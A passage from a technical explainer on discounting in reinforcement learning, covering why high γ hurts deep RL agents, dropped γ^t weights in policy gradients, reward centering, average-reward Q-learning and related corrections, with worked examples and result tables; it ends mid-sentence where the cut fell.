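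A plausible reason is that the common part becomes large at different times. A HalfCheetah that moves at random earns almost nothing, so at γ = 0.999 the common part grows gradually as the robot learns to run. With the added reward, the common part is about 10,000 from the start, before the network has learned anything about which actions are good. This may also explain the large losses on Humanoid, where random actions earn about 4.6 per step, compared with about 8 for a trained SAC agent. Raising γ to 0.999 therefore creates a common part of about 4,600 from the start.

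Noise from summing many observed rewards is a less likely cause. DDPG, TD3 and SAC use one observed reward per update and rely on the critic's estimate for later rewards. PPO uses more observed rewards, but in these experiments their weight was multiplied by 0.95γ at each step. This gives a horizon of about 17 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.999, so the higher γ adds little of this noise. In all four algorithms, rewards hundreds of steps away affect updates almost entirely through the critic, and a higher γ magnifies the critic's errors.

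Wan and colleagues also found that the higher γ hurt performance much less on most tasks with resets when they subtracted an estimate of the average reward from every reward. This technique comes from *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024).

The experiments do not show that γ = 0.999 is always worse. Wan and colleagues used the same learning rates and network sizes for both values of γ, and they note that most of these settings come from episodic tasks and may not suit continuing ones. Every run also stopped after 3 million steps, and a longer horizon usually takes longer to learn. A higher γ might be worthwhile with other settings or longer training, especially if important consequences arrive more than 100 steps after an action.

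## What policy-gradient methods optimise when they discount

By the policy-gradient theorem, the exact gradient of the discounted value from a starting state contains γ twice: inside the action value $Q_\gamma$, which the critic estimates, and in the weight $\gamma^t$ on the update from step $t$. Common implementations of methods such as PPO keep the discounted critic but drop the weight, so their average update is

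$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviews the eight policy-gradient algorithms in the Stable Baselines library, including PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. All eight drop the weight γ^t from their updates, and only one of the accompanying papers mentions this. Two of the papers, on A3C and ACKTR, wrongly present an update without the weight as the gradient of the expected discounted return.

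### A two-step example

Nota and Thomas give an example of the effect of dropping the weight. The agent first either continues, with probability $p_1$, or quits. If it continues, it then either takes a reward of 1, with probability $p_2$, or leaves with nothing. Each probability has its own adjustable parameter, $\theta_1$ for $p_1$ and $\theta_2$ for $p_2$. From the start, the discounted value is $\gamma p_1 p_2$ and the undiscounted return is $p_1 p_2$.

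With γ = 0.9 and both probabilities at 0.5, the possible directions are:

| Direction | Change in $\theta_1$ | Change in $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted value | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Update without the weight $\gamma^t$ | 0.1125 | 0.125 |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The update without the weight matches the discounted gradient for the first decision, because the critic discounts a reward that is one step away. It matches the undiscounted gradient for the second decision, where the reward is immediate.

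This mixture is not the gradient of any third objective. If it were, the changes in that objective implied by the update would sum to zero around any closed loop. Suppose we raise $p_1$ from 0.1 to 0.9, then raise $p_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9, then lower $p_1$ back to 0.1 and finally lower $p_2$ back to 0.1. The implied changes are 0.072, 0.72, −0.648 and −0.08, which sum to 0.064.

Nota and Thomas prove the same thing with derivatives. In any smooth gradient, the second component changes with $\theta_1$ at the same rate as the first component changes with $\theta_2$. Here the first rate is $p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$ and the second is γ times that, so they differ for every γ below 1. The update is therefore not always the gradient of a function, though it can be in some tasks, such as those with single-step episodes.

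The lack of an objective does no harm in this example. Both changes are positive, so the agent learns to continue and take the reward, which is best with or without discounting.

### How the update can lead to the worst policy

Nota and Thomas also rewrite the update as a sum over states:

$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \sum_s w_\theta(s)\, \nabla_\theta V_\gamma(s), \qquad w_\theta(s) = \Pr(s_0 = s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Pr(s_t = s).$$

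The update raises the discounted value of the states the agent visits, giving more weight to those it visits often. But it treats the weights $w_\theta(s)$ as fixed, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits.

In their most extreme example, γ is 0 and the agent has to use the same action probabilities in every state, as can happen with function approximation. It chooses between two actions:

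| Step | Reward for always choosing action 1 | Reward for always choosing action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | +100 | −100 |

The action at step 2 also determines the reward at step 3. Action 1 gives a higher first reward, which is all a completely short-sighted agent optimises, and a higher total reward.

Let $p$ be the probability of action 1. The first step contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, since a critic with γ = 0 leaves out the reward of 100. The sum is negative, so the agent moves towards always choosing action 2, the worst policy by both criteria. With the weight $\gamma^t$, only the first step would count and the agent would learn action 1.

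In this example, any γ above 0.01 corrects the direction. Nota and Thomas point out that similar failures can occur at γ = 0.99 or higher if the delays are long enough. They don't show that such failures are common, and they note that methods without the weight have worked well in practice for reasons that remain unclear.

In a revision from October 2026, Nota and Thomas limit the theorem to the plain update in episodic tasks, with exact action values and data from the current policy. Some later accounts apply it more broadly. *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms*, by Wu, Shi and colleagues, cites it for the claim that popular implementations, including PPO and SAC, "are not estimating any gradient". The theorem does not cover SAC, which reuses old data and adds a reward for randomness. PPO builds a temporary objective from each batch of data, and the theorem does not rule out that PPO's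 update is the gradient of that objective.

### If the target is undiscounted

When the evaluation criterion is the undiscounted return, dropping the weight $\gamma^t$ is correct, because it equals 1 at every step when $\gamma = 1$. The discounted critic is instead what departs from theory, because it estimates $Q_\gamma$ rather than the undiscounted action value that the exact gradient requires.

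Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, made this argument about a family of actor-critic methods. In his example, the state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the agent does. The agent's reward is the negative squared difference between its action and the state, and its average action must be the same in every state. The best average action for the undiscounted return is about 0.5. For the discounted value, it is about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5, because discounting gives more weight to the early states.

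Thomas found that algorithms with the weight $\gamma^t$ learned these lower values, while most of those without it stayed near 0.5, so dropping the weight gave the better undiscounted result. He recommends the weighted versions only when maximising discounted value is essential, because at a small $\gamma$ they use almost no data after the first few steps.

In a continuing task, we can calculate how far the update without the weight is from the gradient of the average reward. The average reward equals $(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)V_\gamma(s)$, so the product rule gives

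$$\nabla \bar r = \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s)}_{\text{update without the weight, per step}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla d_\pi(s)}_{\text{missing term}}.$$

The missing term is how the policy affects the share of time the agent spends in each state. Thomas proves that the methods he studied follow the average-reward gradient if this term is zero, for example when the agent's actions do not influence the states. In most tasks, actions do influence the states, so Nota and Thomas object to a passage in the SAC paper that cites Thomas for the general claim that such methods optimise average reward.

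The two-choice problem with five-step loops shows how much the missing term can matter. If the agent goes right with probability $p$, its average reward is $(1+p)/5$, so the true gradient with respect to $p$ is 0.2. The update without the weight is $0.2(2\gamma^4 - 1)$.

| γ | Update without the weight | Missing term | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.036 | 0.236 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.138 | 0.2 |
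| 0.99 | 0.184 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

At γ = 0.8, the update moves the agent towards the worse loop. The update changes sign at γ = 0.841, which is also the Blackwell discount factor of this problem. The myopia comes from the critic, and restoring the weight $\gamma^t$ would not correct it, because multiplying the update by a positive number does not change its sign.

### The average-reward gradient of Baxter and Bartlett

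The missing term generally shrinks as γ approaches 1, even though the discounted values in it grow without limit. Each value consists mostly of the common part $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels because the shares of time always add up to 1. The remainder is roughly $1-\gamma$ times a sum that involves only the biases of the states.

Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, turned this into an algorithm called GPOMDP. It estimates the gradient of the average reward from one long run, and the agent doesn't need to observe the full state. The algorithm has a discount parameter β, which plays the part of the training discount factor. On each step, the agent does the following:

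1. It chooses an action and computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the change in the parameters that would make this action more likely.
2. It multiplies a running record of earlier changes by β and adds the new one.
3. It multiplies the next reward by this record and includes the result in an average over the run.

An action receives credit for the rewards that follow it, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of β per step. The final average is the estimated gradient.

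The estimate has a systematic error because β is below 1. Statisticians call such an error bias, but it has nothing to do with the bias of a state. Baxter and Bartlett, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a shorter account of the same method, give the bound

$$\text{systematic error} \le C\,\tau\,(1-\beta),$$

where τ is the mixing time and $C$ is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards, the policy and the number of states. The horizon $1/(1-\beta)$ should therefore be long compared with the mixing time. The two-choice problem has an infinite mixing time, so the bound guarantees nothing there, although the table shows the error shrinking quickly.

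Raising β increases the variance of the estimate, in proportion to $1/(1-\beta)^2$ according to *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2011). Going from β = 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the error bound to a tenth but multiplies the variance by a hundred, so the agent needs a run about a hundred times as long to keep the variance the same.

Part of this noise comes from the average reward. If every reward is close to 1, each action gets credit of about $1/(1-\beta)$ whether it was good or bad. Baxter and Bartlett note that subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the variance without changing the expected estimate.

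Baxter and colleagues point out that a small step along an inexact gradient estimate still improves the average reward if the estimate is within 90 degrees of the true gradient. The two-choice problem has a single parameter, so only the estimate's sign must be right, and γ = 0.9 is good enough even though the update is less than a third of its correct size.

### Testing why a discounted critic helps

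A discounted critic can lead to a better undiscounted score for reasons other than noise. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tried to separate noise from the difficulty of learning a good representation, the features a neural network computes from the state before it estimates a value.

One study trained PPO on MuJoCo robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, without the weight $\gamma^t$, and scored it on undiscounted return. It tested critic discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, tuning the learning rate separately for each and averaging results over 30 training runs. The best factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually made performance worse.

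In a second version, the critic learned from one reward and its own estimate of the next state's value, a less noisy target than the sum of all later rewards. This improved performance in four tasks when the discount factor was 1, so noise was part of the problem, but a factor below 1 still performed better.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the noise further by resetting the simulator to the same state several times, trying extra actions and giving the critic the average result. The extra data did little harm at a discount factor of 0.99, but at a factor of 1 performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks. The critic had not trained on the extra next states, so they infer that a critic with a longer horizon generalises less well to unfamiliar states.

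Their most informative test replaced the discounted critic with one that predicts the plain sum of the next $H$ rewards. Changing $H$ changes the horizon without multiplying the noise by a discount factor. They compared two designs:

| What the network learns | Best horizon for the agent |
|---|---|
| Sums over 1, 2, ..., $H$ steps | Usually shorter than 1,024 steps |
| Sums over 1, 2, ..., 1,024 steps, whatever $H$ the agent uses | 1,024 steps almost always among the best |

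A shorter horizon helped mainly when it meant that the network didn't have to learn the longer sums. This supports the view that long horizons need features that are harder to learn. Larger values might explain some of the difficulty, but probably not all of it. In a simulated process with 100 states and random features, Zhang and colleagues calculated the smallest possible error of the value estimates relative to the size of the values. On average, this relative error also grew with γ. They do not claim that a higher γ always makes representation harder.

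All these robot runs had a time limit, and the agent could observe the time. The results are therefore evidence about undiscounted returns over 1,000 steps and may not fully apply to continuing tasks.

### Putting the weight back

Zhang and colleagues also tested PPO with discounted value as the goal. Theory then requires the weight $\gamma^t$, but ordinary PPO still beat the weighted version in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor.

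One explanation is that the network learns useful features from later steps even when their rewards hardly count. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a network with two policies that share features. One policy controls the robot and learns with the weight $\gamma^t$, while the other never acts and learns with the remaining weight, $1-\gamma^t$. This design did better than the weighted version in all eight combinations and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five.

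They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at γ = 0.95. The agent now learned from later steps to do the opposite of what raised the discounted score, and ordinary PPO did much worse than the weighted version in 10 of 12 combinations. Dropping the weight assumes that what the agent learns from late steps also applies to early ones. This assumption is much less of a concern in a continuing task with an undiscounted criterion, because performance at late steps also counts.

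*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) proposes a correction meant to waste less data. Suppose the agent visits the same state at steps 0, 50 and 100. At γ = 0.99, the usual weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The correction gives all three visits the average of these weights, 0.66. In practice, a second neural network learns to predict $\gamma^t$ from the state, and the algorithm multiplies each update by the prediction. If the prediction is exact, the result is proportional to the true gradient of the discounted start-state value.

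They illustrate the need for a correction with an agent that alternates between two states and can't tell them apart. One action earns +1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Without the weight, the contributions of the two states cancel, so the update is always zero. With either correction, the agent learns to prefer the action that earns +1 in the first state, where it always starts.

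Whether this counts as a failure depends on the evaluation criterion. At γ = 0.9, the corrected agent raises its discounted value to 0.53. But every policy in this example has an average reward of 0, so an update of zero is correct when the criterion is average reward.

In larger tasks, Che and colleagues trained on discounted value, tuned γ and reported undiscounted returns. On four MuJoCo robots, PPO with the averaged weight did about as well as ordinary PPO, while PPO with the usual weight $\gamma^t$ did worse. The averaged weight was clearly better on two simpler control tasks, Point Mass and the continuous version of Mountain Car. On a physical robot arm, both corrections did slightly better than ordinary PPO.

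Che and colleagues suggest that the correction helps most when the starting states differ greatly from the states the agent visits later. The two simpler tasks scored 0.27 and 0.56 on a measure of this difference, while three of the four MuJoCo robots scored between 0.06 and 0.10. The fourth robot, Swimmer, scored 0.28 but did not benefit from the correction. The theory doesn't explain why a more accurate gradient of discounted value should raise the undiscounted return, so the gains may depend on how these particular tasks are learned.

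### What a reported discount factor reveals

If a paper reports that PPO with γ = 0.99 scored 3,000 points over 1,000 steps, the 0.99 is almost certainly the critic's discount factor. A reward 500 steps after an action then has less than 1 per cent of its full weight in that action's estimated value, so the agent may miss consequences that take this long to appear.

To find out what an experiment was meant to optimise, a reader has to check whether the code weights updates by $\gamma^t$ and how the score adds up rewards. Without the weight, updates from step 500 count as much as updates from step 0, so a reported discount factor of γ = 0.99 does not show that the agent learned little from that part of the run. It also does not show that the final policy maximises discounted value at γ = 0.99, or that people value a reward 500 steps into a run at less than 1 per cent of an immediate one.

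PPO may score higher with γ = 0.99 than with 0.999 because training is less noisy or the value function is easier to represent, even in a task where consequences 1,000 steps away matter. Such a result supports 0.99 as a training parameter for that algorithm and amount of data, but it is not evidence that a 100-step horizon covers everything important in the task.

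## Training methods that aim at the undiscounted criterion

An engineer who suspects that consequences beyond 100 steps matter can raise γ, but the agent often performs worse because of noise and a large offset shared by all states' values. Researchers have tried three kinds of methods to address this. Reward centering keeps discounting but removes the shared offset, which makes a higher γ usable. Average-reward methods use no discount factor. The remaining methods start from a small γ and correct the values, the rewards or γ itself to reduce the harm from the short horizon.

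### Reward centering

Reward centering subtracts an estimate of the average reward, $\bar R$, from each reward before the agent learns from it. For the value of a fixed policy, the update becomes

$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

The temporal-difference error δ is the difference between the new target and the old estimate. If $\bar R$ is correct, the estimates approach the ordinary discounted values minus $\bar r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, which is the same for every state. In the three-state loop, the centered values of A, B and C are 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04 at γ = 0.9, and 1.01, −1.00 and 0.00 at γ = 0.99. The centered values barely change between these two settings, while the ordinary values grow about tenfold.

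The agent also has to learn $\bar R$. The simplest way is to keep a running average of the rewards it receives, $\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta(r - \bar R)$. This works if the agent learns about the policy it follows. Many algorithms instead learn off-policy, meaning they learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. Q-learning, for example, learns about the greedy policy while the agent sometimes explores. The running average then estimates the reward rate of the policy the agent follows, rather than the one it is learning about.

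In *Reward Centering*, Naik and colleagues demonstrate the problem with seven states in a row. Stepping off the right end pays 7, stepping off the left end pays 1, and either step returns the agent to the middle. The target policy goes left or right with equal probability and has an average reward of 0.25. When the data came from a policy that went right 70 per cent of the time, the running average of rewards, $\bar R$, climbed to about 0.5. An error of $k$ in $\bar R$ shifts every value by $k/(1-\gamma)$, so at γ = 0.99 this error of about 0.25 shifts the values by about 25, as much as leaving the rewards uncentered. Reweighting the data by how likely each action is under the target policy does not solve the problem, because it corrects the mix of actions but not the mix of states.

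Their alternative, value-based centering, updates $\bar R$ with the temporal-difference error. Combined with Q-learning, it is

$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta,$$

where η sets how fast $\bar R$ moves relative to the values. In the seven-state test, a version of this update for fixed policies came much closer to 0.25.

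Each step adds αδ to one entry of the table and ηαδ to $\bar R$, so if everything starts at zero, $\bar R$ always equals η times the sum of the table. Naik and colleagues use this fact to show that the method belongs to a family of algorithms that Devraj and Meyn had already proved to converge. The proof requires a table of values, suitably shrinking step sizes, and a fixed behaviour policy that keeps reaching every state-action pair.

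The limit of $\bar R$ is not exactly the average reward. In the special case where the policy visits all pairs equally often, $\bar R$ approaches

$$\frac{\eta\,|S||A|}{1-\gamma+\eta\,|S||A|}\;\bar r(\pi).$$

With 20 pairs and γ = 0.99, setting η to 1/16 removes more than 99 per cent of the common part, and setting it to 1/256 removes 89 per cent. Partial removal still helps, because the aim is only to keep the values small.

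Centering does not lengthen a short-sighted agent's horizon. In the two-choice problem at γ = 0.8, it lowers the value of both loops by the same amount, so the agent still goes left. To lengthen the horizon, the engineer has to use the greater stability that centering provides to raise γ.

Centering can also ruin an episodic task. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero. All routes then look equally good regardless of length, a problem that continuing tasks do not have.

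### How well centering works

Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on a queue in which jobs of four priorities arrive one at a time. The agent accepts or rejects each job, knowing its priority and how many servers are free. An accepted job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and occupies a server for a random time. They ran each setting 50 times for 80,000 steps. The agent received less reward during training when γ was close to 1 without centering, but with centering its results improved as γ increased all the way to 1, for a wide range of η.

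| γ | Size of learned values without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.5 | 0.51 |

The uncentered column also suggests why a high γ was slow. Multiplying a value by $1-\gamma$ should give roughly the average reward. The result is about 2.7 at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.99, but only 1.4 at γ = 0.999, so the estimates at γ = 0.999 had probably reached only about half their final level when training stopped.

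The results were similar when the task was pushing a puck to changing targets or balancing a pendulum. Ordinary Q-learning improved and then got worse as γ rose, while the centered version did not get worse. In a third task, catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning still worked with a high γ, but its results varied widely when the experimenters added a constant to every reward, and centering removed this sensitivity.

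Wan and colleagues then added value-based centering to DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on their 15 MuJoCo tasks. They compared average reward over all of training, so an improvement can mean faster learning as well as a better final policy. On Humanoid with automatic resets, centering increased the margin over random actions by 103 per cent for DDPG, 110 per cent for TD3, 58 per cent for SAC and 13 per cent for PPO. Across all 60 combinations of task and algorithm, the largest decrease was 7 per cent. Centering also improved DQN by an average of 11 per cent on six Atari games.

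The MuJoCo averages are less informative. SAC improved by 158 per cent on average, but almost all of that comes from Swimmer, where it improved by 2,273 per cent because uncentered SAC had learned so little. Without Swimmer, the average improvement is 7 per cent.

Centering also made the agents less sensitive to constants added to the rewards. On HalfCheetah with automatic resets, adding 100 to every reward changed the results of the centered algorithms by less than 5 per cent.

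A high γ remained a problem on some of the larger tasks. The table shows how raising γ from 0.99 changed each algorithm's final advantage over random actions:

| Task and setting | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with resets, uncentered, γ = 0.999 | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
| Humanoid with resets, centered, γ = 0.999 | −3% | −13% | −9% | −7% |
| Humanoid with resets, centered, γ = 1 | −3% | −1% | −10% | −9% |
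| Ant without resets, uncentered, γ = 0.999 | −47% | −60% | −41% | −21% |
| Ant without resets, centered, γ = 0.999 | −10% | −66% | −41% | −19% |
| Ant without resets, centered, γ = 1 | −16% | −53% | −48% | −22% |

Centering removed most of the damage on Humanoid, but on the Ant without resets it clearly helped only DDPG. None of the algorithms learned that task well even at γ = 0.99, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a higher γ makes an already unsolved task harder. Large common values therefore can't fully explain the trouble with long horizons, and centering doesn't make the differences between states easier to learn.

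The running average is theoretically wrong for DDPG, TD3 and SAC because they learn off-policy, but it still increased the advantage of DDPG and TD3 on Humanoid by about 90 per cent. Both explore by adding a little noise to the actions of the policy they are learning about, so the reward rate during exploration is probably close to that policy's own.

### Learning without a discount factor

Average-reward methods look for action values that satisfy

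$$\bar r^* + q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + \max_{a'} q(s',a')\,\bigr],$$

where $\bar r^*$ is the best attainable average reward and $q(s,a)$ measures how much more total reward than average the agent collects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An early algorithm of this kind is R-learning, which Anton Schwartz published in 1993. It updates the action values with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\,r - \bar R + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

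and updates $\bar R$ only after steps on which the agent took the action it rated highest, so that exploratory actions don't distort the estimate.

Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced differential Q-learning in 2021. It keeps the update for $Q$ but changes $\bar R$ by ηα times the bracketed error after every step, including exploratory ones. According to Naik and colleagues, the 2021 paper proved that its algorithms converge. The value-based update in reward centering comes from this work, and Q-learning with value-based centering becomes differential Q-learning when γ = 1.

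Suppose a warehouse agent currently estimates an average profit of $1,000 a day. It places a large order, which leads to a loss of $500 today. It had given this action a value of 200, and the best action tomorrow has a value of 2,000 because the shelves will be full. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the update goes as follows:

1. The error is −500 − 1,000 + 2,000 − 200 = 300.
2. The value of the large order rises by a tenth of this, from 200 to 230.
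3. The estimated average profit rises by a hundredth of the error, from $1,000 to $1,003.

The warehouse lost money that day, but the estimate rises because the order put the warehouse in a better position than the agent had expected. A running average with the same overall step size of 0.01 would have fallen to $985.

In the two-choice problem, the best average reward is 0.4 per step, or 2 per five-step loop. The right loop earns 2 and the left loop earns 1, so the method learns that going left is worse by 1. The difference is still 1 with loops of 1,000 steps, whereas a discounting agent would need a γ above 0.9993 to prefer going right.

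Without discounting, adding the same number to every action value leaves all the errors unchanged, so the equation above doesn't determine their overall level. Differential Q-learning determines this level because each update changes $\bar R$ by $\eta$ times the change in the action value. If $\bar R$ and all the action values start at zero, the values must add up to $\bar R/\eta$.

### States that the agent must be able to reach

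Differential Q-learning uses a single $\bar R$ for all states, which makes sense only if the best attainable average reward is the same everywhere. Suppose an agent learns from the records of robots in two separate wings of a building, where the best average reward is 3 in the east and 5 in the west, and $\bar R$ settles at 4. Every update then pushes values up by about 1 in the west and down by about 1 in the east, without end. Discounting limits this drift when the states are not connected. With centering and γ = 0.99, the values stop at about +100 in the west and −100 in the east.

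Wan and colleagues designed their reset-free tasks so that the robot can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good. They left out Hopper, a one-legged robot that cannot stand up after a fall. When an agent can get trapped in bad states, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, and a low reward rate after getting trapped doesn't show that the agent learned poorly.

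Even when an agent can escape from poor states, it may not find the way out. In a task where a robot must stand up from the floor, DDPG stayed in a small region of poor states for long periods. When the experimenters added resets at random times, with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per step, the final advantage over random actions rose by 35 per cent for DDPG and by 201 per cent for SAC. These agents used discounting, but an average-reward agent that explores in the same way would face the same difficulty.

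### Average-reward methods with neural networks

Several researchers have adapted neural-network algorithms to average reward. Zhang and Ross (2021) modified TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to create ATRPO, and Hisaki and Ono (2024) modified SAC to create RVI-SAC. RVI-SAC subtracts a smoothed summary of the action values instead of a separately learned $\bar R$. Wan and colleagues note that both papers and two others reported improvements over the discounted versions on continuing MuJoCo tasks.

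They didn't test these algorithms, but they tried a simplified form of the idea behind RVI-SAC, subtracting the mean action value of a fixed batch of recorded states and actions. This helped in some tasks and hurt in others. For example, DDPG's advantage on Humanoid rose by 99 per cent, while PPO lost 81 per cent of its advantage on Swimmer. Value-based centering gave better results overall.

The centered runs with γ = 1 do not discount, so they also provide evidence about average-reward learning. In the five tasks with automatic resets, removing the discount factor changed the final advantage by less than 10 per cent in 18 of the 20 combinations, compared with centering at γ = 0.99. Both exceptions were PPO runs, which lost 17 per cent on HalfCheetah and 15 per cent on Ant. When the robot had to stand up without resets, the losses ranged from 11 per cent for TD3 to 54 per cent for SAC. Removing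 discounting therefore did little harm in the tasks that the algorithms could already learn, but it rarely improved their results, perhaps because these robots do not need a horizon much longer than 100 steps.

### Estimating a long horizon from a short one

Tang and colleagues leave the learned values at a small γ and use them to estimate the values at a higher factor γ′. The two are related by

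$$V_{\gamma'}(s) = V_\gamma(s) + (\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\gamma')^{t-1}\, V_\gamma(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The sum uses the short-horizon values of later states as rewards, but it still contains γ′, so computing it exactly is as hard as the original problem. The first-order approximation replaces γ′ inside the sum with γ, so the agent needs only a second short-horizon calculation that builds on the first. Repeating this step gives higher-order approximations.

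For a reward $k$ steps away, the first-order approximation replaces the weight $\gamma^k$ with $\gamma^k + k\gamma^{k-1}(\gamma'-\gamma)$. These are the first two terms of the Taylor series of $(\gamma')^k$ around γ, which gives the method its name. Going from γ = 0.99 to γ′ = 0.999, the weights are:

| Order of approximation | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
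|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary discounting at 0.99) | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Exact weight at 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The first-order correction helps a good deal with consequences about 100 steps away and hardly at all with those 1,000 steps away. Tang and colleagues prove that the error at order $K$ is at most

$$\left(\frac{\gamma'-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{K+1}\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma'}.$$

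In this example the fraction is 0.9, so each additional order reduces the bound by only 10 per cent. At γ′ = 1 the fraction is 1 and the argument no longer holds, so they allow an undiscounted target only in tasks that eventually end.

Higher orders also add noise, because the agent estimates each term from samples. In a random problem with ten states, the error fell as $K$ increased, then rose slightly. The best order was lower when the short-horizon values were noisier.

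For robot control, they added a first-order correction to PPO and scored it on undiscounted return over 1,000 steps. It generally learned faster or reached higher scores than PPO with γ = 0.99 or 0.999. It worked best when the corrected estimate made up only 1 per cent of the final estimate and the ordinary discounted estimate made up the rest. By the formula, this mix raises the weight of a reward 100 steps ahead only from 0.366 to 0.369, so the improvement is hard to attribute to a longer horizon.

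Tang and colleagues also applied the expansion to the weight $\gamma^t$ in the policy gradient, which gives later steps of a run somewhat less influence than ordinary PPO does. They suspect this improved the scores because runs have a time limit, so an action near the end has little time left to affect the score. A continuing task has no such limit, so the improvement may not carry over.

### Changing the rewards

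Another option is to leave γ unchanged and change the agent's rewards. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, train a second network to produce rewards that lead a short-sighted agent to a high undiscounted return.

In an example adapted from theirs, going left gives a reward of 0.5 on each of two steps, while going right gives 0 and then 2. At γ = 0.2, the discounted return is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so the agent chooses left and gets half the possible total reward. If one unit of the reward for going right moved from the second step to the first, the discounted return for right would be 1.2 and the agent would choose it, although the total would still be 2.

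Tessler and Mannor prove that suitable rewards exist for any γ above 0 when a run has a known, finite length. One solution divides the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the last reward of a 1,000-step run by about 23,000. In a task without an end, the multiplier would grow without limit. Another solution adds $(1-\gamma)$ times the value of the next state under the best policy to the reward, but that value is what the agent is trying to learn.

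In practice, the second network learns from pairs of recorded stretches of experience. Let $\tilde G_i$ be the discounted sum of the new rewards over stretch $i$. The network treats

$$\frac{e^{\tilde G_i}}{e^{\tilde G_i}+e^{\tilde G_j}}$$

as the probability that stretch $i$ had the higher undiscounted sum of real rewards, and training makes this prediction more accurate. The agent learns from the new rewards at the same time.

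They tested the method with TD3 on Hopper, using runs of up to 1,000 steps and five training runs per setting. The scores are average undiscounted returns:

| γ | TD3 | TD3 with reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The new rewards helped most when γ was too small for the task. At γ = 0.98, they made up most of the shortfall relative to γ = 0.99. They did not reduce the instability at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the best setting for both versions, the improvement was 7 per cent, which could be due to chance given standard deviations of 246 and 141 across five runs.

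The recorded stretches were at most 100 steps long to save computation, so the network never directly learned about consequences that take more than 100 steps to appear. Longer stretches would remove this restriction, but the method already needs much more computing time than ordinary TD3.

### Changing the discount factor during training

A small γ is most useful early in training, when data are scarce, so it is natural to increase γ as the agent learns. With ordinary values, this requires a lot of relearning. When γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99 in the three-state loop, the value of A has to rise from 11 to 101.

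Naik and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a shortcut that uses reward centering. When the discount factor changes to $\gamma'$, the agent keeps its centered values and recalculates the part common to all states as $\bar R/(1-\gamma')$. For state A, this immediately gives 100 + 1.07 = 101.07, compared with a true value of 101.01. An agent could then shorten its horizon whenever its surroundings change and lengthen it again once they are predictable.

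Some methods adjust γ automatically, such as the meta-gradient method of Xu and colleagues (2018). Tessler and Mannor object that this method evaluates each adjustment by the discounted return at γ = 0.99. It therefore still optimizes for a 100-step horizon, even if γ changes during training.

The theory has advanced further for small problems. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, study Q-learning in which both the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the discount factor $\gamma_t$ follow a schedule:

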